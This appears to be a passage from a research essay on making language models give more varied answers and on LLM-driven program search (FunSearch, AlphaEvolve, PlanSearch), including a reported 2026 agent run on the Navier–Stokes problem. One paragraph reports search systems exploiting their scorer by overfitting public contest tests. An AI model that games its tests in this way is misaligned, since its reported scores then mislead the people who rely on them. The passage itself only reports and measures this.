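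If a model gives its default answer 90% of the time and each of ten alternatives 1% of the time, five separate runs produce about 1.5 different answers on average, while a list of five without repeats always has five. But the model also has a default when asked for a list. If it writes nearly the same five items every time, twenty lists contain few more different answers than one. The version with several turns therefore keeps the earlier lists in the conversation and asks for five more.

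The pass@k formula doesn't apply to the items because they aren't independent draws. Their frequencies also don't show how often the model would give each answer if asked for only one. The probabilities the model writes beside the answers are part of its text and may differ from the probabilities it uses to select tokens.

The list may matter more than the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

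| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieved 93% of the improvement for jokes, about a third for poems and almost none for stories, so the rest of the prompt seems to help with longer pieces. That could be due to the probabilities or to the instruction to sample at random.

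When the prompt states the target distribution, a model can match it closely by listing examples in a single response. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared ten prompts on five such tasks. The eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time had average errors of at least 0.43 (total variation distance), even with step-by-step reasoning. The other two, which asked for a list of examples or for written probabilities, each had an error of 0.03.

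For uses that need a separate answer for each simulated person, the same study varied the wording of survey questions and the order of their options from call to call. This reduced the error against real survey results by 21%, a much smaller reduction than asking for the whole distribution achieved.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested asking models for lists of answers to real chatbot requests. The study allowed 18 open models 50 answers per request and measured the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total. The best model for each prompt scored 18.5% when asked for one answer at a time, 19.7% when asked for two and 23.8% when asked for every answer it could think of. Quality declined further down the lists, and answers written one at a time were better on average.

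The measure gives heavy weight to quantity. OLMo-2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, was the overall winner for these requests. On the test requests it gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 28 for a model chosen at random, but their average quality was lower (3.0 against 3.7). A user who reads only a few suggestions would probably prefer a different model.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an outside test of Verbalized Sampling on long stories, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Verbalized Sampling raised both variety and quality over ordinary prompting in all four combinations of model and story set. Zhang and colleagues had found a loss of quality in small models. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and tasks.

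### Training on unusual good answers

Each kind of request needs its own prompt, and the model's answers without that prompt stay as narrow as before. Training can change those answers directly. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO objective but changes which pairs of answers the model learns from.

DivPO samples a pool of answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers over the most common kind of poor answer, whereas ordinary DPO typically pairs the best answer with the worst. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words or if a model acting as judge rates it as unusual. If a good story about beekeeping appears once in a hundred samples and weak stories about dragons appear thirty times, training makes the beekeeping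 story more likely and a dragon story less likely.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the task mentioned earlier of generating random people, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had named more than 10% of them Astrid. DivPO increased the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and up to 46% over DPO, with better quality than DPO. Raising the temperature instead had sharply reduced quality.

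The same study reports a 75% increase in "story diversity" at about the same quality. In that test, the models wrote five keywords for a story with a given title, and keywords are much easier to vary than a plot. The test with random people was also narrow, since it used a single prompt.

### Rewarding a whole set of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward instead. (The version in the ICML conference programme has the title *Escaping the Mode*.) Their model reasons once and then writes K different answers. For answers a₁ to a_K and a set Y* of correct ones, the reward is the number that are correct:

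R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*]

The term 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*] is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. When only one answer is correct, the model gets the reward if any of its K guesses is right, as in pass@K. A separate format reward discourages duplicates. Ordinary RLVR rewards a second-best guess only when the model gives it as its single answer, whereas this method can reward it when the model lists it alongside its top guess.

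Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 and compared it with a copy trained in the usual way and sampled three times:

| Task | Score for correct answers | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
| Questions with facts removed | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| Short programs | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |

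The maximum score is 3 for programs and 1 for the other tasks. Writing three answers after one stretch of reasoning saved about half of the tokens or more. But in the diagnosis row, the new model's first answer was right less often.

They also gave the copy trained in the usual way the prompt asking for three answers. It scored 0.67 on diagnoses, 0.23 on questions and 0.95 on programs. The prompt alone therefore accounted for about 30% of the improvement on diagnoses, 60% on questions and none on programs. On diagnoses and questions, the prompt alone already made nearly all the answers different, so training mainly improved the additional answers.

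### One model in six roles

MoDA, a method from September 2026, trains a model to vary its answers only on request (*Forty Shades of Blue*, 2026). During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a system message such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ.

Each answer earns a reward for quality. It earns a further reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five answers, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Penalties stop the model from gaining distance by switching languages or writing at great length. After training, users can leave out the role message to get an ordinary single answer.

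With the roles, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original. On four open-ended benchmarks, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version trained with DivPO. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7.0 points higher than the DivPO version's, with reasoning switched off throughout.

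The distances should be interpreted with some caution because the reward was also a distance between embeddings, and a model can learn to increase this distance without producing more ideas. The shades of blue are easier to interpret because they can be counted. However, those 100 answers came from prompts with different role numbers, so some of the variety comes from changing the prompt, as with the shuffled puzzles. The model may still give a narrow range of answers for each role.

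### Varied examples and trained noise

Other researchers have changed the training target or the training data. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that every high-reward answer has substantial probability in the distribution that training aims for. They report better quality and more variety in language models and in models that design chemicals. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* studies fine-tuning with several responses to each prompt, because training on only one can favour some valid kinds of response and neglect others.

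For PRISM, their October 2026 method, Xu and colleagues collected answers to each training prompt from several teacher models and selected a set that covered as many different features as possible. They also added random noise to the numbers that represent certain special tokens in the prompt, in training and in use. They intended the model to learn to use each draw of noise to choose among the valid answers.

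They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with parts of the method removed. The table gives the results for stories, with variety measured by embeddings and quality by two judge models, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, noise in use only | 33.4 | 40.5 |
| Selected examples, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
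| Selected examples, noise in training only | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Full PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Noise lowered the quality of answers from a model that had not trained with it. In PRISM, the selected examples account for most of the added variety and the noise for most of the added quality. This is a little surprising, because if the noise mainly determined which answer the model gave, removing it should have reduced variety more. Verbalized Sampling scored slightly higher than PRISM on variety in this test (42.1) but almost 9 points lower on quality.

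The gains were smaller on problems with checkable answers. Given 64 attempts per problem, a Llama model trained with PRISM solved 79.0% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 76.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Revealed, new or merely reworded

Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any answer a new prompt brings out was already available under some prompt. Methods that train the model are harder to classify. DivPO trains the model on its own sampled answers. In the keyword test it chose from 100 answers per title, so the answers it reinforced were ones the original model could give within about a hundred runs. DivPO may also make other unusual answers more likely, but we can't tell from a count of different names whether the original model would ever have given them.

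MoDA and multi-answer training also start from the model's own attempts. They could improve its ability to find answers as well as make existing ones more frequent, two possibilities also debated for RLVR. PRISM has the clearest route to new answers because its examples come from other models. Even with PRISM, more variety doesn't prove that the answers are new to the model. Checking would require drawing many samples from the original model or giving it cues towards particular answers.

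Some of the measured variety is superficial. Puri and colleagues counted programs as different if their syntax trees differed. In one of their examples, three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate results they store. The second counts digits in a loop. Puri and colleagues would count three different programs here, though a person would probably see two approaches.

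The strongest evidence that the effect is not purely superficial comes from human ratings of Verbalized Sampling's poems, stories and jokes, and from questions with countable answers, such as US states. For most of the training methods, the main results on open-ended writing come from embeddings and model judges.

### Can a prompt restore what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the variety of Olmo 3's answers through its training and conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Zhang and colleagues, who tested something different, conclude that prompting can reduce the loss.

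Karouzos and colleagues kept the requests and decoding settings fixed, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Their only change at inference was to suppress the Think models' reasoning, and this did not reliably restore variety. They didn't test list prompts, role prompts or shuffled presentation, so their result isn't evidence about those methods.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of prompting a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model for poems at similar training stages. The base model's variety score was 45.4%. With separate requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling thus preserved about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with about a quarter for separate requests.

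So the claim that nothing at inference can help is wrong, at least for poems. The prompt didn't restore everything, though some of the missing third may have been bad poetry not worth restoring. It also didn't change what the model does when a user simply asks for a poem.

A provider could change that without retraining by having the model write twenty candidates, using an ordinary program to pick one at random, and showing the user only that one. Zhang and colleagues simulated donors in much this way in their experiment, generating several candidate replies at each turn and choosing one at random. The drawback is that the model must write many replies for every one used. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards each answer needs only one run.

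## Systems that search with scoring and memory

In most of the experiments described so far, every run started afresh, so later runs couldn't build on a good partial answer from an earlier one. A search system scores the answers, keeps the promising ones in an archive and puts some of them into later prompts. The model's weights don't change, but later answers are drawn from p(y | x, archive) instead of p(y | x). Best-of-n sampling isn't search in this sense, because the scorer picks a winner only after the model has written all the answers.

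### Ten billion tries or five hundred

As an invented example, suppose a solution needs five steps in a fixed order, and the model proposes the right next step with probability 1/100. An independent run gets all five right with probability (1/100)⁵, so the first success takes ten billion runs on average. Now suppose a program can recognise each right step and keep it in the prompt. Each step then takes 100 proposals on average, so all five take about 500.

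Keeping the steps replaces a product with a sum. If step i has probability pᵢ, the average number of tries is:

- for independent runs, 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅)
- for stepwise search, 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₅

A step that the system keeps works like the cues in the puzzle experiments, except that the system found it, so no researcher had to know it in advance.

The saving depends on two conditions. Something must be able to score partial progress, and every step must itself be reachable once the earlier ones are in place. The table changes one thing about the example at a time:

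| Version of the example | Independent runs | Search |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 billion | 500 |
| The scorer recognises the first two steps only as a pair | 10 billion | 10,300 |
| The scorer recognises only the complete solution | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| One step has a probability of one in a billion | 10¹⁷ | about 1 billion |
| Every step has a probability of 1/2 | 32 | 10 |

The last row matters for strong models. If a model usually gets each step right, memory saves few tries, and the longer prompts may use more compute than those tries would have.

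Scoring errors also compound across steps. If the scorer in the original example accepts 1% of wrong steps, only about 3% of five-step chains are correct at every step. This is one reason to pursue several lines of work at once.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes its best-known result, on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions per dimension, so that no three lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set known before FunSearch had 496.

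FunSearch doesn't ask the model for the points. It asks for a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program, written by the researchers, then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The search repeats five steps:

1. **Proposal:** The model reads two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and writes a third.
2. **Evaluator:** A program runs the new function and scores it by the size of the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid sets.
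3. **Archive:** The system stores the surviving functions in separate groups called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best function of a surviving island.
4. **Selection:** It picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
5. **New prompt:** The two functions go into the next prompt.

The search started from a function that gave every point the same priority and found a set of 512 points. It used an ordinary code-writing model, without further training, and took on the order of a million samples. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Each run is a random draw, so the pass@k formula applies to whole runs as well as to individual samples. At that success rate, about 100 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

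*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which uses the same loop with stronger models that edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The prompts also include scores and other results from earlier tests. New programs are run on easy tests first, and on harder ones only if they do well. According to the paper, thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch needed millions.

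AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years. AlphaEvolve produced the program that found this method through a chain of 15 edits to a standard optimisation program. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google engineer Tamulevičius has since announced that the system is generally available to Google's cloud customers.

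In both systems, the language model can write a program that finds the final object instead of writing the object itself. For the matrices, the model wrote a program that found the 48 multiplications by numerical optimisation. For many of the other problems, each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. A program that the model writes fairly often can therefore find an object that the model would almost never write out directly. This advantage comes from asking for programs, not from the archive, so independent sampling of programs has it too.

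The model's biases also affect a search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch tended to find symmetric solutions, although few solutions are symmetric. They attribute this partly to the selection of short programs and partly to the model's tendency to write human-like code. The set of 512 points has striking similarities to the Hill cap, a much older construction in six dimensions. The set was new, but the model's bias toward familiar structure probably helped FunSearch find it.

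### Sampling ideas before programs

Repeated samples of a program often differ in small details but share the same faulty idea. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, tested how much the idea matters. They had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 programming problems that it solved only sometimes, and then 25 programs for each idea. The success rates of individual ideas tended towards 0% or 100%, so once an idea has failed a few times, more programs based on it add little.

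Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas first:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem.
2. The system forms every combination of up to two observations, including none. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the system combines these in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting set into a plan in ordinary language. It then has to assume that the plan is wrong, criticise it and write another.
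5. The model turns every plan into a program, usually 300 to 400 per problem.

PlanSearch is a borderline case of search. Earlier output shapes later prompts, but nothing scores the observations, and many of them may be wrong. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) points out that PlanSearch uses no traditional search algorithm. In effect, it gives the model hundreds of different prompts, much like the shuffled puzzles, except that the model supplies the variation.

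The table shows the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. "Idea first" means that the model writes one plan and then one program, with no combining of observations:

| Model | One attempt | 200 repeated samples | 200 samples, idea first | 200 samples, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
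| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

Writing the idea down first accounts for about two thirds of PlanSearch's gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain almost disappears with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. o1-mini had less room to improve, and it may also have already been varying its ideas while it reasoned. The larger gains may therefore not carry over to current models, most of which also reason before they answer.

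The columns compare equal numbers of programs, but PlanSearch uses more computation on each one. Wang and colleagues report that it also outperforms ordinary sampling at equal computation if the budget is large enough. With a single attempt, it often did worse than ordinary sampling because a wider range of ideas leaves less probability for the best one.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A record found by a search system doesn't show that the search was necessary, since the same money might have bought enough independent samples. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and compared it with two much simpler methods:

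- **Independent sampling** is best-of-n applied to programs.
- **Sequential sampling** draws a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. It doesn't favour programs with high scores.

Every method had $20 per problem, models from the Gemini 2.5 family and a prompt with little expert knowledge. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling on six. Five of the problems show the range of outcomes:

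| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
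| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences could be chance. The results are still evidence against the idea that these systems work because of elaborate selection. They are weaker evidence against the importance of memory, because sequential sampling also feeds earlier programs back to the model. Independent sampling, which has no memory, did worse than ShinkaEvolve on five of the nine problems.

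Evidence from other tasks on whether memory helps is mixed. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with 24 hours for each, while independent sampling did so in only two. On ten hard optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs, sequential and independent sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have kept building on poor early programs for too long, which independent runs can't do.

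The $20 budget was small, and no method came near AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres with it. But Gideoni and colleagues cite Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), who later spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to score a partial proof finely enough.

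How a problem was formulated mattered more than the search method. For the uncertainty inequality, which comes from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result for circle packing in all three runs with its usual hints, and in one of three without them.

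### What changes during a search

If memory works as in the five-step example, a run should build up new structure step by step. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four search systems, on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The final best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Most of the other rounds went into dead-end branches.

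In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. An identical line isn't necessarily a repeated idea, since changing a number back and forth also restores old lines. But the repetition shows that an archive of good programs doesn't stop a model from returning to discarded choices.

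The most common edits changed numerical settings, such as the number of restarts in an optimisation routine. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was less common but more likely to raise the score. To see how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimiser adjust only their numbers, with 24 evaluations each. For 13 of 15 programs, tuning matched or beat the run's best score. In one case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program from it gave 0.886.

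Much of a search's progress seems to come from the prompts it builds up. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases where a run had reached a new best score and gave the model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically achieved about 76% of the original score. So the record programs were partly due to luck, but the prompts made fairly good programs likely.

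Search can also exploit weaknesses in its scorer. On contest problems, the systems worked with public tests, and Pelleriti and colleagues then scored the results on the private tests that decide the real ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

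### Ten thousand agents

The largest searches of 2026 use agents, which can plan, run programs and check intermediate results over many hours. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent.

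According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in the proof checker Lean and verify it.

The run shows that an organised search can reach an answer that no single attempt had given. A long proof suits stepwise search because it consists of lemmas, smaller results that the agents can prove and check one at a time. But the number of agents and hours doesn't show how much the agents built on each other's work, or whether at least one of 10,000 independent attempts would also have succeeded.

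The origin of the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, extensively and had a breakthrough on August 15. Willison quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that the work in Codex influenced OpenAI's direction.

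OpenAI says it started the effort on September 1 because of rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and because its new model was much stronger than earlier ones. Buckmaster says the company told him that the model did not look up user data. He says the company did not answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions.

The dispute matters here because a search is easier when it starts with a key idea than when it has to find that idea. In the five-step example, a hint that supplies one ordinary step saves only 100 of 500 tries. If that step had a probability of one in a billion, the hint would save almost all of the tries. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely OpenAI's agents were to find the approach unaided, so even settling who knew what would not show how much a hint would have helped.

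### How much each part contributes

A successful search combines a model, a scorer, the surrounding program (often called the scaffold) and people's decisions about what to search for. Researchers can't tell from the final result alone how much each contributed, but they can estimate this with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part and rerun the system with everything else unchanged.

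The results of such tests vary between systems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results depended little on the choice of model, whereas Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with better models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type. On one problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's reported value with three other models, without being adjusted for them. A fourth, smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, needed 50 extra rounds. On that problem, at least, neither AlphaEvolve's models nor its scaffold was essential.

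The human contribution is the hardest to measure because people often contribute both before and during the search. After FunSearch improved a bound related to cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, the researchers read the winning program and noticed a symmetry. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and reached 2.2202. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. A published list of prompts and results would show little of that work.

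Outsiders can't do the ablations for large commercial runs because they have neither the model nor the budget. In the Navier–Stokes case, two reruns would be especially informative. One would give the same model the same total computation, split across independent attempts. The other would repeat the organised search with an equally strong model whose training data ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project.
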